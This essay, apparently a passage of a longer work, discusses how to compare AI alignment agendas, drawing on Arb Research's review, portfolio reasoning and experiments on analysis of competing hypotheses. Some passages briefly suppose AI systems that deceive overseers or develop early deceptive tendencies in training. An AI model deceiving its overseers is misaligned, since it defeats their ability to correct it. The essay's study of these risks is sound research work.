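Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many full-time staff work on each agenda and lists critiques of that agenda. The table gives five of the review's entries.

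| Agenda | Aim | Staff | Critiques listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret | 50–100 | 5 |
| Data attribution | Trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples | 30–60 | None |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how systems form concepts and how to translate between them | 1–10 | 4 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1–10 | "Hard to find", with a few pointers |
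| Tiling agents | Let an AI system modify itself without losing its goals | 1–10 | None |

If agendas were ranked by how few critiques they have, sparse coding would come last and tiling agents would tie for first. But some of the critiques of sparse coding exist because people tried it. In one, Google DeepMind researchers who had been working on the technique reported negative results and gave it lower priority. Another is the finding that the method learns different features when researchers repeat it on the same data, which the review lists both as a critique and as one of the agenda's own results. Nobody has produced comparable results about tiling agents, which is mostly theory.

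The link between staff and critiques is loose, as data attribution and natural abstractions show. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, so a blank may mean only that a critique was hard to find. The count also misses flaws that critics haven't found, so a plan with ten serious flaws, of which critics have found eight, will score worse than a plan with twenty, of which they have found two.

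One method software engineers use to estimate how many bugs remain in a program could also help here. Two reviewers look for flaws separately and then compare lists. Suppose the first finds eight flaws and the second finds six, with four on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first's flaws, which suggests that the second finds about half of all flaws and that there are about 12 in total. If only one flaw is on both lists, the estimate rises to 48. The method needs reviewers who work independently. Two people who have read the same well-known critique will both list its objections, and the estimate will be too low.

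Detailed plans also attract more objections. If a plan specifies human judges, critics can doubt the judges, but they will find little to object to in "we will find a reliable way to supervise the system." The vague plan does have an advantage, since researchers could fill it in many ways and only one of them has to work. But they have to choose one before they can build it, and the objections to that version will then apply.

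### Agendas set themselves different tests

Arb Research also records how bad a case each agenda is meant to handle. Sparse coding is aimed at the average case and debate at the worst case. Failing to stop a superhuman system that was trying to deceive us would therefore count against debate, given its aim, but researchers in sparse coding might reply that they never promised to stop such a system. The agendas also address different problems. The review's companion website, also called *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to the difficulty of keeping an AI system willing to accept correction.

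Researchers can even use the same term for different tests. Many divide alignment into outer alignment, which is roughly whether the training objective captures what people want, and inner alignment, whether the trained model pursues that objective. Imagine that developers train a robot to fetch a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a corridor. Someone moves the coin, and the robot runs to the right and ignores it. Whether this is a failure of outer alignment depends on whose definition the analyst uses:

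- Researchers who want a mechanistic account ask how the robot would behave after perfect training on unlimited data, which nobody can check.
- Researchers who put experiments first ask whether any of the feedback in training was wrong. None was, so the fault lies in how the robot generalised.
- On the definition that John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses, the developers chose the wrong objective. The right one would have its optimum at what people want in every possible situation.
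- Christiano sets the distinction aside and starts with cases in which no single mistake matters much, so that developers can correct the robot and carry on.

An analyst who scores plans from all four groups must first choose one test, such as whether a system of a stated capability avoids causing a catastrophe. *Disagreements about Alignment* proposes that researchers try to agree on a narrower question: whether an agenda, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning a highly capable system. People can agree on that while disagreeing about whether the agenda will succeed.

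### Believing in a plan and working on it

At best, a count of objections helps to estimate how likely a plan is to work. A research funder also needs to know whether the plan is worth working on. Philosophers of science use the term "pursuit" for working on an idea to find out whether it succeeds, which is different from believing that it will. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan argued that scientists should accept the research tradition with the best record of solving problems, but could reasonably pursue one with a weaker record if it was improving faster. One of his examples is John Dalton's atomic theory, which attracted early nineteenth-century chemists more by its promise than by what it had achieved.

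In 1970, Imre Lakatos argued that every research programme starts out with much evidence against it. For example, the English chemist William Prout suggested in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element was a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's at about 35.5, and better measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. A century later, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with masses close to 35 and 37. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its supporters' revisions led to new predictions and some of these came true, and degenerating if the revisions only explained away failures. The same test would help an analyst decide whether a repair to an alignment proposal deserves credit.

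Whether to pursue an idea also depends on the time and money it would take. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce advised scientists to test an unlikely hypothesis early if the test required little of either. Rune Nyrup, who developed Peirce's view in a 2015 paper, argues that the explanatory power of a hypothesis can be a reason to pursue it without being a reason to believe it.

Together these ideas make a good case for working on some plans that face many objections. A few months of experiments might show whether the objections hold, and the results might help other plans that depend on the same assumption. If a plan would also be very valuable, a small chance of success may be enough to justify working on it.

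But some objections should stop the work. Dung and Mai mention the proposal to build only AI systems as capable as those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, so nearly every technical objection disappears and the plan would have an excellent inconsistency score. The plan fails because developers have strong reasons to build something better, and many would. No amount of research on 2010-level systems would change that. *Disagreements about Alignment* gives a more technical example, Stuart Armstrong's argument that observers can attribute any values to a human being. People's behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, so we cannot infer what they want from behaviour without assumptions about how well they pursue it. This rules out a plan to learn human values from behaviour alone, but not one that adds defensible assumptions about human reasoning.

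An objection is therefore fatal if no feasible revision would answer it. Supporters and critics could mark fatal objections separately before anyone tallies the others. The distinction between believing a plan will work and thinking it worth pursuing also disappears when a company has to decide whether to rely on the plan. A 10 percent chance of success may justify a research grant, but it could not justify deploying a dangerous system.

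### Choosing plans that fail for different reasons

A funder who can support several plans does not necessarily want the ones that rank highest. Suppose Plans A and B each have a 30 percent chance of working, and they fail for the same reason, so that either both work or neither does. Plan C has only a 15 percent chance, but its success is independent of theirs. Going by the ranking, a funder with money for two plans would choose A and B. The chance that at least one works is then 30 percent, no better than with A alone. With A and C it is

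1 − (0.70 × 0.85) = 0.405, or 40.5 percent.

The second plan helps only if the first fails, so it should be judged by its chance of working in that case. If A fails, C still has a 15 percent chance of working, but B has none. B could easily be the better choice if it failed for only some of the same reasons as A. Since B works 30 percent of the time overall, its chance of working when A fails is below 15 percent only if its chance when A works is above 65 percent. A few shared objections would not usually make two plans that strongly correlated.

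Dung and Mai make the same point about safety techniques that developers use together. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others to one that fails less often. They also point out that some techniques may be hard to combine. Adding human feedback or interpretability to current training methods is fairly easy, but Scientist AI calls for a new design. A plan that doesn't combine with the others may still be worth keeping in reserve if developers can tell that the first plan is failing while there is time to switch.

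The 40.5 percent figure also holds only if the funder can pay for both plans in full. If sharing one budget cut A's chance to 22 percent and C's to 11 percent, the chance that at least one worked would be 30.6 percent, hardly better than spending everything on A. In Philip Kitcher's model of this trade-off, from *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), each extra scientist who joins a method raises its chance of success by less than the last one did, so at some point the next scientist would do more good on a less promising method. If everyone chose the most promising method, nobody would try the other. Kitcher showed that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants the credit has a reason to avoid a method that many others are already using.

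In 2010, Kevin Zollman studied what happens when scientists learn from each other's results. His historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Researchers largely dropped this idea after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In Zollman's simulations, groups that shared all their results learned faster but settled on the worse option more often, because a misleading result led everyone to abandon the better one at once. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues showed in 2017 that this happens mainly when there are few researchers and the options are hard to tell apart. Both conditions seem to hold in much of alignment research. If every funder followed one published ranking, a mistaken objection could end work on a good plan everywhere.

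### Scoring the disagreements instead

ACH fits better if the hypotheses are claims about the world that lead researchers to prefer different plans. For example, AI capabilities will either jump suddenly or they won't, and no research team can make a false answer true. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) diagrams such claims, with arrows to the approaches that each answer favours. One question is whether existing machine-learning methods will scale to human-level AI. Anyone who plans to build a safe system by scaling up those methods should expect that they will, while someone who doubts it has a reason to do more basic research into intelligence. Another question is whether a catastrophic failure would be very hard to recognise or anticipate. If it would be, developers need something close to proof of safety in advance; otherwise, they may be able to correct mistakes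 as they go.

Supporters of different plans can rate the same evidence on these questions, and some of that evidence is already available. Machine-learning systems have become far more capable since 2019, which is much more likely if the methods scale than if they don't. An analyst could use ACH, or preferably likelihoods, to estimate the probability of each answer and then ask which plans would remain viable if that answer were true.

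The table tries this for two questions: whether AI systems will leap far beyond human abilities, and whether strong tendencies to deceive will emerge early in training. It uses Dung and Mai's judgments about which techniques are vulnerable to what. The probabilities, 30 percent for the leap and 40 percent for early deception, are illustrative, as is the assumption that the two are independent. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

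| | Neither | Early deception only | Leap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .42 | .28 | .18 | .12 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Survives | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Debate | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fails |

Debate has a 70 percent chance of surviving, representation engineering 60 percent and weak-to-strong generalisation 42 percent. At least one of debate and representation engineering survives in every column except the last, which gives an 88 percent chance that at least one of them survives. Adding weak-to-strong generalisation to either one does not raise the chance that at least one plan survives, because it survives only where both of the others do. The table shows which plans depend on the same claim, so the analyst does not have to estimate separately how closely their failures are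 related.

"Fails" is too strong for most of these cells, since Dung and Mai say only that a technique might fail under those conditions. The arrows in the 2019 diagram likewise represent loose evidential relations, not logical implication. A researcher might believe that machine learning will scale and still choose basic research, because they think alignment needs a deeper understanding of intelligence than capability does. An analyst could replace each "survives" or "fails" with a probability, but this would require more guesses. Each added yes-or-no question also doubles the number of columns, so ten questions would need 1,024. In practice, the analyst would have to pick the few questions that most affect the choice of plans.

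Some questions are not yet defined clearly enough to treat this way. The diagram includes the question of whether the first human-level AI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, but researchers have no agreed definition of "goal-directed", and some would rather postpone the question until they do. Other important claims are missing because the diagram covers only technical matters. Dung and Mai think companies will probably be unwilling to pay for the safest techniques if these make their systems less capable. A plan could fail for that reason even if it is right on every disputed technical question.

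A plan that survives the evidence against it may still not work. Debate, for example, relies on its own assumption that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, and no general claim about the future of AI settles whether that is right. The analyst still has to examine each plan's particular weaknesses, but can first separate out the disagreements that affect many plans at once.

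## Experiments on whether the method improves accuracy

The four-tribes problem shows that the inconsistency score can rank hypotheses wrongly even when exactly one of them is true. But analysts don't have to follow the score, and filling in a matrix might improve their judgment in other ways. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same problem with and without ACH and comparing their answers. The problems, none of which involved research plans, were much closer to what Heuer had in mind, so if ACH doesn't help with them, there is less reason to expect it to help with alignment proposals.

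### A trial with British analysts

Mandel and colleagues gave the four-tribes problem to 50 analysts who had signed up for training at a British intelligence organisation. Most were new to the work, and on average they were about 28 years old and had 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose 25 of them to take a half-day course in ACH before they saw the problem, and told them to work through all eight steps. The other 25 took the course afterwards and could use any approach they liked. The researchers still gave them some of the same prompts, asking them to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives.

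Everyone then gave a probability for each tribe, and separate probabilities that the detainee was hostile and that he was friendly. They also rated the usefulness of each of the twelve facts.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the gap between an analyst's probability and the calculated one, and averaged it over the four tribes. An analyst who gave Conda 60 percent instead of 46 would be off by .14 on that tribe. The average error was .26 with ACH and .21 without it. Random numbers would have given .33. If ACH had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large between the groups about one time in seven, so the trial doesn't establish that ACH made the analysts less accurate. But a large benefit is unlikely, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from ACH reducing the error by .02 to ACH increasing it by .11.

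Much of the error arose because the analysts' probabilities didn't add up to 100 percent, as they should have, since the detainee belongs to exactly one of the four tribes. On average they added up to 154 percent without ACH and 177 percent with it. When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee was hostile or friendly, their probabilities added up to almost exactly 100 percent. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people give a list of specific possibilities more total probability than the broader category that contains them. ACH has no step in which analysts check their probabilities against one another.

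Analysts ranked the hypotheses badly both with and without ACH, and the difference between the two groups was negligible. Mandel and colleagues tested ranking because a supporter could argue that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, so inflated totals don't matter. They compared the order of each analyst's probabilities with the correct order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the average was .29 with ACH and .24 without it.

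ACH did help the analysts recognise useful evidence. The researchers calculated how much each fact improved the chance of picking the right tribe, and compared this with the analysts' ratings of its usefulness. The correlation was .68 with ACH and .17 without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Working along the rows of a matrix seems to draw attention to the evidence that separates the hypotheses, as Heuer hoped.

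Among analysts who used ACH, those who judged the usefulness of evidence well were hardly more accurate than the rest, whereas among those who did not use it, good judges of usefulness tended to make smaller errors. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this and want someone to repeat the test. They tentatively suggest that ACH users examine the evidence carefully, one row at a time, but then combine it with a crude sum.

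They give an example of how crude the sum can be, in which three analysts agree about the evidence but reach different rankings. All three think that five items count mildly against Hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against Hypothesis B. They all give A five single minuses, but they differ on how strong a contradiction must be to earn a double minus. One analyst gives B three double minuses, for a score of six, and ranks A first. Another gives B two double minuses and a single, which makes a tie. The third gives B three single minuses and ranks B first.

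### What the analysts did with the method

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work from the same trial. Only 5 of the 25 analysts who had learned ACH chose a tribe by counting contrary evidence alone. Another 19 also counted supporting evidence, and one counted only supporting evidence. Because most of the analysts did not follow Heuer's rule, the trial tested ACH as new users apply it.

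Such departures may be common. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 report that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. British analysts' official handbook also encourages them to count support, because it has them score each item's likelihood from 0 to 4 and add up the scores.

The table compares the two groups. Some of the totals are below 25 because not every analyst's notes contained enough to judge.

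| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
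| Ranked two or more tribes as equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH users were more thorough, but most of them ignored the base rates, which ACH does not mention, and this hurt their accuracy. An analyst who ignored all twelve facts and used each tribe's share of the population as its probability would have had an average error of about .10, less than half that of either group. That analyst would still have ranked the wrong tribe first, because Dengo is the largest tribe but Conda is the most probable.

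The ties probably come from the rating scale, because converting exact percentages into five grades of consistency will often give two tribes the same total. Nine of the ACH users also reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their own matrix, so the matrix would have misled any colleague who used it to trace their reasoning.

About a third of each group chose the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The trial was so small that it could easily have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points from ACH. Across both groups, 4 of the 5 analysts who applied their scoring rule consistently chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 who did not, but these numbers are also too small to show whether consistency helps.

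### Counting repeated evidence

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a procedure that breaks Bayes' rule into parts. Participants played analysts and judged the probabilities of three hypotheses. Neither method made their judgments more accurate, and ACH made them less coherent, meaning that the judgments broke the rules of probability more badly than before.

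The researchers also averaged the participants' answers. These averages were less accurate after people used ACH than before, and the gap widened as the averages included more people. One possible reason is that ACH led people to make the same mistakes, since averaging cancels errors only when they are in different directions.

Two of the facts in this experiment were perfectly correlated, so one of them was redundant. Karvetski and Mandel report that people using ACH tended to rate the two facts as if they were independent. People did this even more when the researchers made the redundancy more obvious.

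Karvetski and Mandel have a plausible explanation for this seemingly backwards result. A user who notices that two rows follow the same pattern may copy the ratings from one to the other. Each row looks right on its own, because the repeated fact fits each hypothesis as well as the original did. The mistake comes when the user adds the rows together. The Bayesian procedure didn't solve the problem either, perhaps because Bayes' rule can't correct for an overlap that the user hasn't accounted for.

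Double counting is therefore a mistake people make when using ACH, as well as a flaw in its arithmetic. One critic of debate might object that human judges will fail to follow the arguments, and another that a persuasive AI system will mislead them. If both objections rest on the same weakness in the judges, telling the raters about the overlap may not stop them from counting it twice. Merging the duplicates before anyone rates them would be safer. But most objections overlap only in part, and the experiment doesn't show how well people handle that.

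### Vague and unreliable evidence

Real intelligence reports seldom contain exact percentages. In a larger experiment, Karvetski and Mandel gave verbal evidence from doubtful sources to 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. The participants imagined working for a law enforcement agency and judged whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. In every case, a background check made one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants made claims about the suspect. Each informant had a code from a NATO rating system. A1 means that the informant is completely reliable and the information is completely credible. F3 means that nobody can judge the informant's reliability and that the claim is "possibly true".

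Evidence like this has no single correct interpretation, so the researchers first asked each participant what probability he or she attached to each phrase and code, then used the answers to calculate what that participant should conclude. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75 percent, and thinks an F3 informant is right 55 percent of the time and an A1 informant 95 percent. In one case, the background check and an F3 informant both point to a street artist, while an A1 informant says the suspect is in a gang. The background check gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a street artist, and the F3 informant's report raises them to about 3.7 to 1. The A1 informant's report then divides them by 19, leaving odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of a gang member, or a probability of 84 percent.

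Participants in the ACH condition followed the scoring of a widely used program, which weights each contradiction by credibility and relevance, up to four points. The control group went straight to the probabilities. Karvetski and Mandel then applied five tests of coherence.

| What a coherent person would do | What the participants did | Difference with ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the hypothesis they had rated more probable | Did so 74 percent of the time | None detected |
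| Give matching answers when two cases differ only in which hypothesis each item favours | Answers differed by .18 without ACH and .22 with it | Slightly worse, on the edge of statistical significance |
| Give two probabilities that add up to 100 percent | Totals averaged between 113 and 121 percent | None detected |
| Reach the conclusion that their own figures imply | Agreed on the likelier hypothesis 65 percent of the time | None detected |
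| Give no weight to uninformative evidence | Gave it about 30 percent of the weight of decisive evidence | Measured only with ACH |

The participants were also too cautious. Their own figures implied probabilities an average of 33 percentage points away from 50–50, but the probabilities they gave were an average of 13 points away after the researchers corrected the totals. ACH made no difference to their caution either.

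ACH users tended to rate a claim in favour of whichever hypothesis the informant had named, even when they considered the claim as likely to be false as true, which made it uninformative. At 30 percent of full weight, three such claims could almost cancel out one from a completely reliable informant. Objections to an alignment proposal might add up in the same way, if raters give a minus to every objection they can't assess. Karvetski and Mandel did not collect these ratings from the control group, so people may make the same mistake without ACH.

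With 227 participants, this experiment had a much better chance of detecting a benefit than the British trial. But the participants weren't analysts, they learned ACH from a single slide and on-screen instructions, and each case had only three items of evidence. Coherence is also different from accuracy, since someone who answered 50–50 in every case would pass several of the tests without reading the evidence.

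### Would ACH do better on real problems?

Mandel and colleagues expect supporters of ACH to object that the tasks were artificial, because working analysts don't get a complete list of hypotheses or exact figures for every piece of evidence. The researchers accept this, but see no reason why a method that fails to help with clear evidence should help with ambiguous or deceptive evidence.

This is a good answer about the scoring, because adding up minuses won't become more reliable when the ratings are harder to make. It is less convincing about the early steps. The experimenters supplied the hypotheses and the evidence, so nobody could benefit from thinking of an explanation that others had missed, which is the purpose of Heuer's first step. Everyone in the British trial also worked alone, so it didn't test supporters' belief that a matrix helps colleagues find the source of a disagreement.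 Dhami and colleagues know of little evidence for that belief. A half-day course may also be too short for people to learn the method well.

Another possible objection is that the "correct" answer in the British trial depends on the twelve facts being independent. If religion added no information beyond age, an analyst who chose Bango would have been right. Mandel and colleagues found no sign in the analysts' answers that any had considered such overlaps. The inflated totals would be mistakes even if the facts did overlap, because the probabilities of four mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to 177 percent.

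Intelligence organisations often defend techniques like ACH as better than nothing. Mandel and Tetlock think this is probably wrong, and they reject the assumption that analysts without a formal technique must be relying on flawed intuition. The control group's behaviour in the British trial supports them on the second point. Sixteen of its 25 analysts drew a matrix without being told to, and most of those who scored the evidence used a rule of their own.

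There is little other evidence on accuracy. Stephen Coulthart concluded in a 2017 review that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base", but Mandel and colleagues point out that nearly all the earlier studies measured bias instead of accuracy, often with very few participants. They mention one unpublished comparison from 2014 in which the people who did not use ACH were the most accurate, but its author gave too little detail to make the result reliable. Mandel also took part in all the experiments described here. A trial by researchers with no stake in the dispute, using problems where people have to come up with the hypotheses themselves, would add a lot to this evidence.

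### What did reduce the error

Mandel and colleagues had more success by adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards. First they changed each analyst's probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to one. If an analyst had given the four tribes .20, .30, .40 and .30, which total 1.20, the nearest set that adds up to one is .15, .25, .35 and .25. The correct probabilities also add up to one, so this adjustment can never increase the straight-line distance between the analyst's answer and the correct one.

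Across all 50 analysts, the average error fell from .23 to .15. The correction helped ACH users more because their totals were more inflated. After it, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Dividing each probability by the total would have worked slightly better, with an error of .13. Neither method changes which tribe an analyst puts first, so this step alone doesn't help someone who only wants a ranking.

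The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to .09. Together, the two steps removed 61 percent of the original error. Most of the benefit from averaging came with the first three analysts.

Averaging analysts' estimates can reduce error even if none of them knows anything about the question. Suppose one analyst gives Conda 30 percent, another gives it 70, and the correct figure is 46. They are off by 16 and 24 points, but their average of 50 is off by only 4. If both estimates had been too high, the error of the average would have equaled their average error. The error of the average is therefore never larger than the analysts' average error, and it is smaller whenever some estimates are too high and others too low.

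Random answers show how much of the improvement can come from this effect. A single set of random probabilities, corrected to add up to one, had an average error of .21. The average of many such sets approaches 25 percent for each tribe, which has an error of about .13. Averaging therefore cuts the error by more than a third even when the answers contain no knowledge. Even after the correction, a typical analyst did no better than someone who answered 25 percent for every tribe.

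The analysts' average contained some real knowledge. Its error was lower than .13, and its ranking of the tribes improved as the group grew, which did not happen with random answers. But it was only slightly more accurate than the population shares the analysts were given, and all these figures come from a single problem. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the analysts whose original answers were more coherent. This had helped in earlier studies where people answered from general knowledge, perhaps because the more coherent people knew more. Here everyone had the same information, and the weighted average did slightly worse than the unweighted one.

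The evidence for averaging outside the laboratory is similarly doubtful. A 2018 study reported that a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, which combined many analysts' forecasts, was substantially more accurate than conventional analysis. Mandel (2019), who had recommended such methods, advised readers to be sceptical of that comparison and of the idea that the wisdom of the crowd explained the result.

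Training can also make individuals' judgments more coherent. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a short lesson in laying out a probability problem as counts of cases, much as the medical example does with its 10,000 people. The share of analysts who always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53 percent before the lesson to 83 percent after it. He tested them immediately after the lesson, so the benefit may not have lasted.

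A funder could easily average estimates for alignment proposals by asking at least three people to judge separately how likely each plan is to work. Averaging would help less if they had all learned their views from the same critics. The coherence correction needs more care because the plans' chances of success don't have to add up to one, though other rules of probability still apply. For example, if a reviewer gives Plan A a 30 percent chance of working and Plan B 20 percent, the chance that at least one works can't be more than 50 percent. A reviewer who puts it at 60 percent needs to change at least one of the three figures.

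## Experiments on whether the method reduces bias

Heuer designed ACH mainly to counter bias, so it might be worth using even if it doesn't make judgments more accurate. Bias is a serious worry when researchers compare alignment proposals, because many have spent years on one proposal and earn their living from it. Expert witnesses in court cases are in a similar position. Their assessments tend to lean towards the side that hired them, a bias psychologists call adversarial allegiance.

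### Experts hired by one side

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes how this bias can arise. The expert comes to feel part of a team, more readily notices evidence that suits the team, and often depends on the team for money. The same could be true of a researcher with an agenda. The paper cites a 2013 study by Murrie and colleagues, in which experts' risk scores for offenders depended on whether they believed they were working for the prosecution or the defence. The effect was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits than on a more standardised tool.

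To find out whether ACH reduces the bias, Otzipka and Volbert recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany, who had all passed a short test on how experts assess the credibility of witnesses. Participants all read the same, deliberately ambiguous summary of a suspected case of child sexual abuse. Before that, they learned from a letter and a record of a phone call whether they had been hired by the defence, the court, or the accessory prosecution (a lawyer who represents the victim alongside the public prosecutor). The defence and the accessory prosecution pressed their own view of the case, while the court mentioned evidence on both sides.

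The researchers had 86 of the participants use ACH. Their matrix had three hypotheses: the account was true, the alleged victim was lying, or other people's suggestions had shaped the account. These participants picked 3 to 20 pieces of information from the file, then followed Heuer's steps from filling in the matrix to ranking the hypotheses.

The other 73 followed the usual German procedure. Since 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has required experts to consider and reject alternative explanations before they call a statement credible, so the control group also had to test alternative hypotheses, but without a matrix. The experiment therefore compares ACH with a looser version of the same idea, and it can't show whether ACH is better than no method.

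Participants rated the credibility of the allegations from 0 to 100 and named the evidence that had influenced them most. Two coders marked each item as favouring the defence (−1), the accessory prosecution (+1) or neither (0). Each participant's Evidence Score was the average of these marks.

| Hired by | Evidence Score, usual procedure | Evidence Score, ACH | Credibility, usual procedure | Credibility, ACH |
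|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory prosecution | −.66 | −.71 | 28 | 27 |
| Court | −.72 | −.78 | 24 | 32 |
| Defence | −.80 | −.94 | 22 | 19 |

Every group stressed reasons for doubt, as the German rules encourage, but participants working for the defence did so more than those working for the accessory prosecution. The difference of .19 was only just significant (p = .047). Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the sides (p = .060), perhaps because they were low in every group and left little room for a difference. ACH had no significant effect on either measure.

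The gap in Evidence Scores between the two sides was wider with ACH than in the control group, at .23 compared with .14. Of the 31 people who worked for the defence and used ACH, 26 named only evidence that favoured the defence. Otzipka and Volbert wonder whether ACH can make allegiance bias worse, but they advise caution because the effect wasn't significant. Another possible explanation is that ACH users named fewer items, about four on average compared with five or six in the control group, and a short list is more likely to be one-sided by chance.

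Participants working for the defence also rated the difficulty of the case at about 35 out of 100, while those working for the court rated it at about 48. Otzipka and Volbert think the defence's one-sided briefing made the case look simpler than it was. A researcher who finds it easy to choose between alignment agendas may have had a similarly one-sided briefing from colleagues.

Simpler remedies haven't worked well either. In 2020, Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance with similar letters, then told some people to consider the evidence on both sides and gave others three alternative scenarios, but neither remedy helped. In 2023, Arbiyah and colleagues introduced an alternative scenario before people read the file. They found a very small effect, and only after pooling two experiments.

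### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Two earlier studies used a real event with no agreed cause, the April 1989 explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the American battleship USS Iowa. The crew may have rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction may have caused a spark, or the gun captain may have planted a device to kill himself and others.

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence on the explosion, in four rounds of 15. After each round, the participants divided 100 points among the three explanations by how likely each seemed. They also rated each piece of evidence against each explanation, from 2 (strongly supports it) to −2 (strongly contradicts it). The ACH group gave these ratings while reading, and the control group gave them at the end.

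In this study, participants' confidence in an explanation after one round had a correlation of about .31 with how they rated the evidence in the next. There should be no such correlation if people judge evidence on its merits. Participants mistook contrary evidence for support, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. The bias was in how strong they rated the evidence to be. They might give supporting evidence a 2 if it favoured the explanation they already preferred and a 1 if it favoured another. This would be hard to notice in a matrix of alignment proposals, since two reviewers could agree on the direction of every objection and still reach different totals.

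Across all participants, this correlation was .28 with ACH and .36 without it, which was not a significant difference. The result changed when Cheikes and colleagues separated the 12 participants who had worked as intelligence analysts from the 12 who had not.

| Participants | Correlation with ACH | Correlation without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | .19 (7 people) | .77 (5 people) |
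| Experience as an analyst | .30 (5 people) | .18 (7 people) |

ACH seems to have greatly reduced the non-analysts' bias and had no effect on the analysts'. Lehner and colleagues published this work in a journal in 2008, and it has become the main evidence that ACH can reduce confirmation bias in lay people.

The evidence is weak. The comparison rests on 12 people, and analysts were among them only by an accident of recruitment. The statistical test treated the five non-analysts without ACH as 45 observations, because each person contributed to nine correlations, one for each explanation in three of the rounds. These observations aren't independent, because anyone who gives one explanation more points has to give the others fewer, and one unusually stubborn person could affect all nine correlations. The control group might also have adjusted their ratings to fit the conclusion they had just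 reached. Cheikes and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they could check only the analysts.

ACH also seems to have reduced people's readiness to see support everywhere, which had worried Heuer. Participants sometimes read a meaning into evidence that the researchers considered irrelevant to an explanation. In the last three rounds, people without ACH took such evidence as support 61 times out of 78, while people with ACH did so 53 times out of 101. The tendency to see support was no stronger for the explanation a person preferred, so it wasn't confirmation bias.

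*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) reports a study of groups analysing the same explosion. Convertino and colleagues published the study in 2008. The 27 student participants all used ACH in a computer program. The researchers gave each of them a role, such as Navy expert or FBI expert, and early evidence that favoured one explanation. By the end, everyone had access to 80 items of evidence that supported the three explanations equally, so an unbiased person would have given each about 33 percent.

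Nine participants worked alone, and the rest worked in groups of three whose members could chat and look at one another's matrices. In uniform groups, all three members started with the same explanation, and in mixed groups, each started with a different one. The table gives participants' average belief in the explanation they started with.

| | After the first round | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups | 57% | 72% |
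| Mixed groups | 56% | 47% |
| Working alone | 62% | 41% |

Every participant used ACH, so the study can't show whether ACH reduced bias. It does show that ACH didn't stop people in like-minded groups from becoming more convinced by evidence that was balanced overall. Participants included about 69 percent of both the supporting and the contrary evidence in their matrices. But they included more of the evidence that supported their own explanation than of the evidence that supported its rivals, and they gave it more importance. Like-minded groups exaggerated the importance of this evidence more than mixed groups did.

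Mixed groups did no better than people working alone, although both did better than uniform groups. Pirolli suggests that the effort of working together may have cancelled out the benefit of different views, and members of both kinds of group complained of having too little time. There were only three groups of each kind, so the result is suggestive at best.

### Studies that found no effect

*The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) describes an experiment that Martha Whitesmith ran in 2016 on the version of ACH that the British government was teaching its analysts. Participants worked on a disguised version of the intelligence about Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons that the United States had used to justify the 2003 invasion. Whitesmith looked for confirmation bias and for serial position effects, which occur when the order of the evidence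 affects the conclusion. ACH had no statistically significant effect on either. Only 46 people took part, and few of them worked in intelligence.

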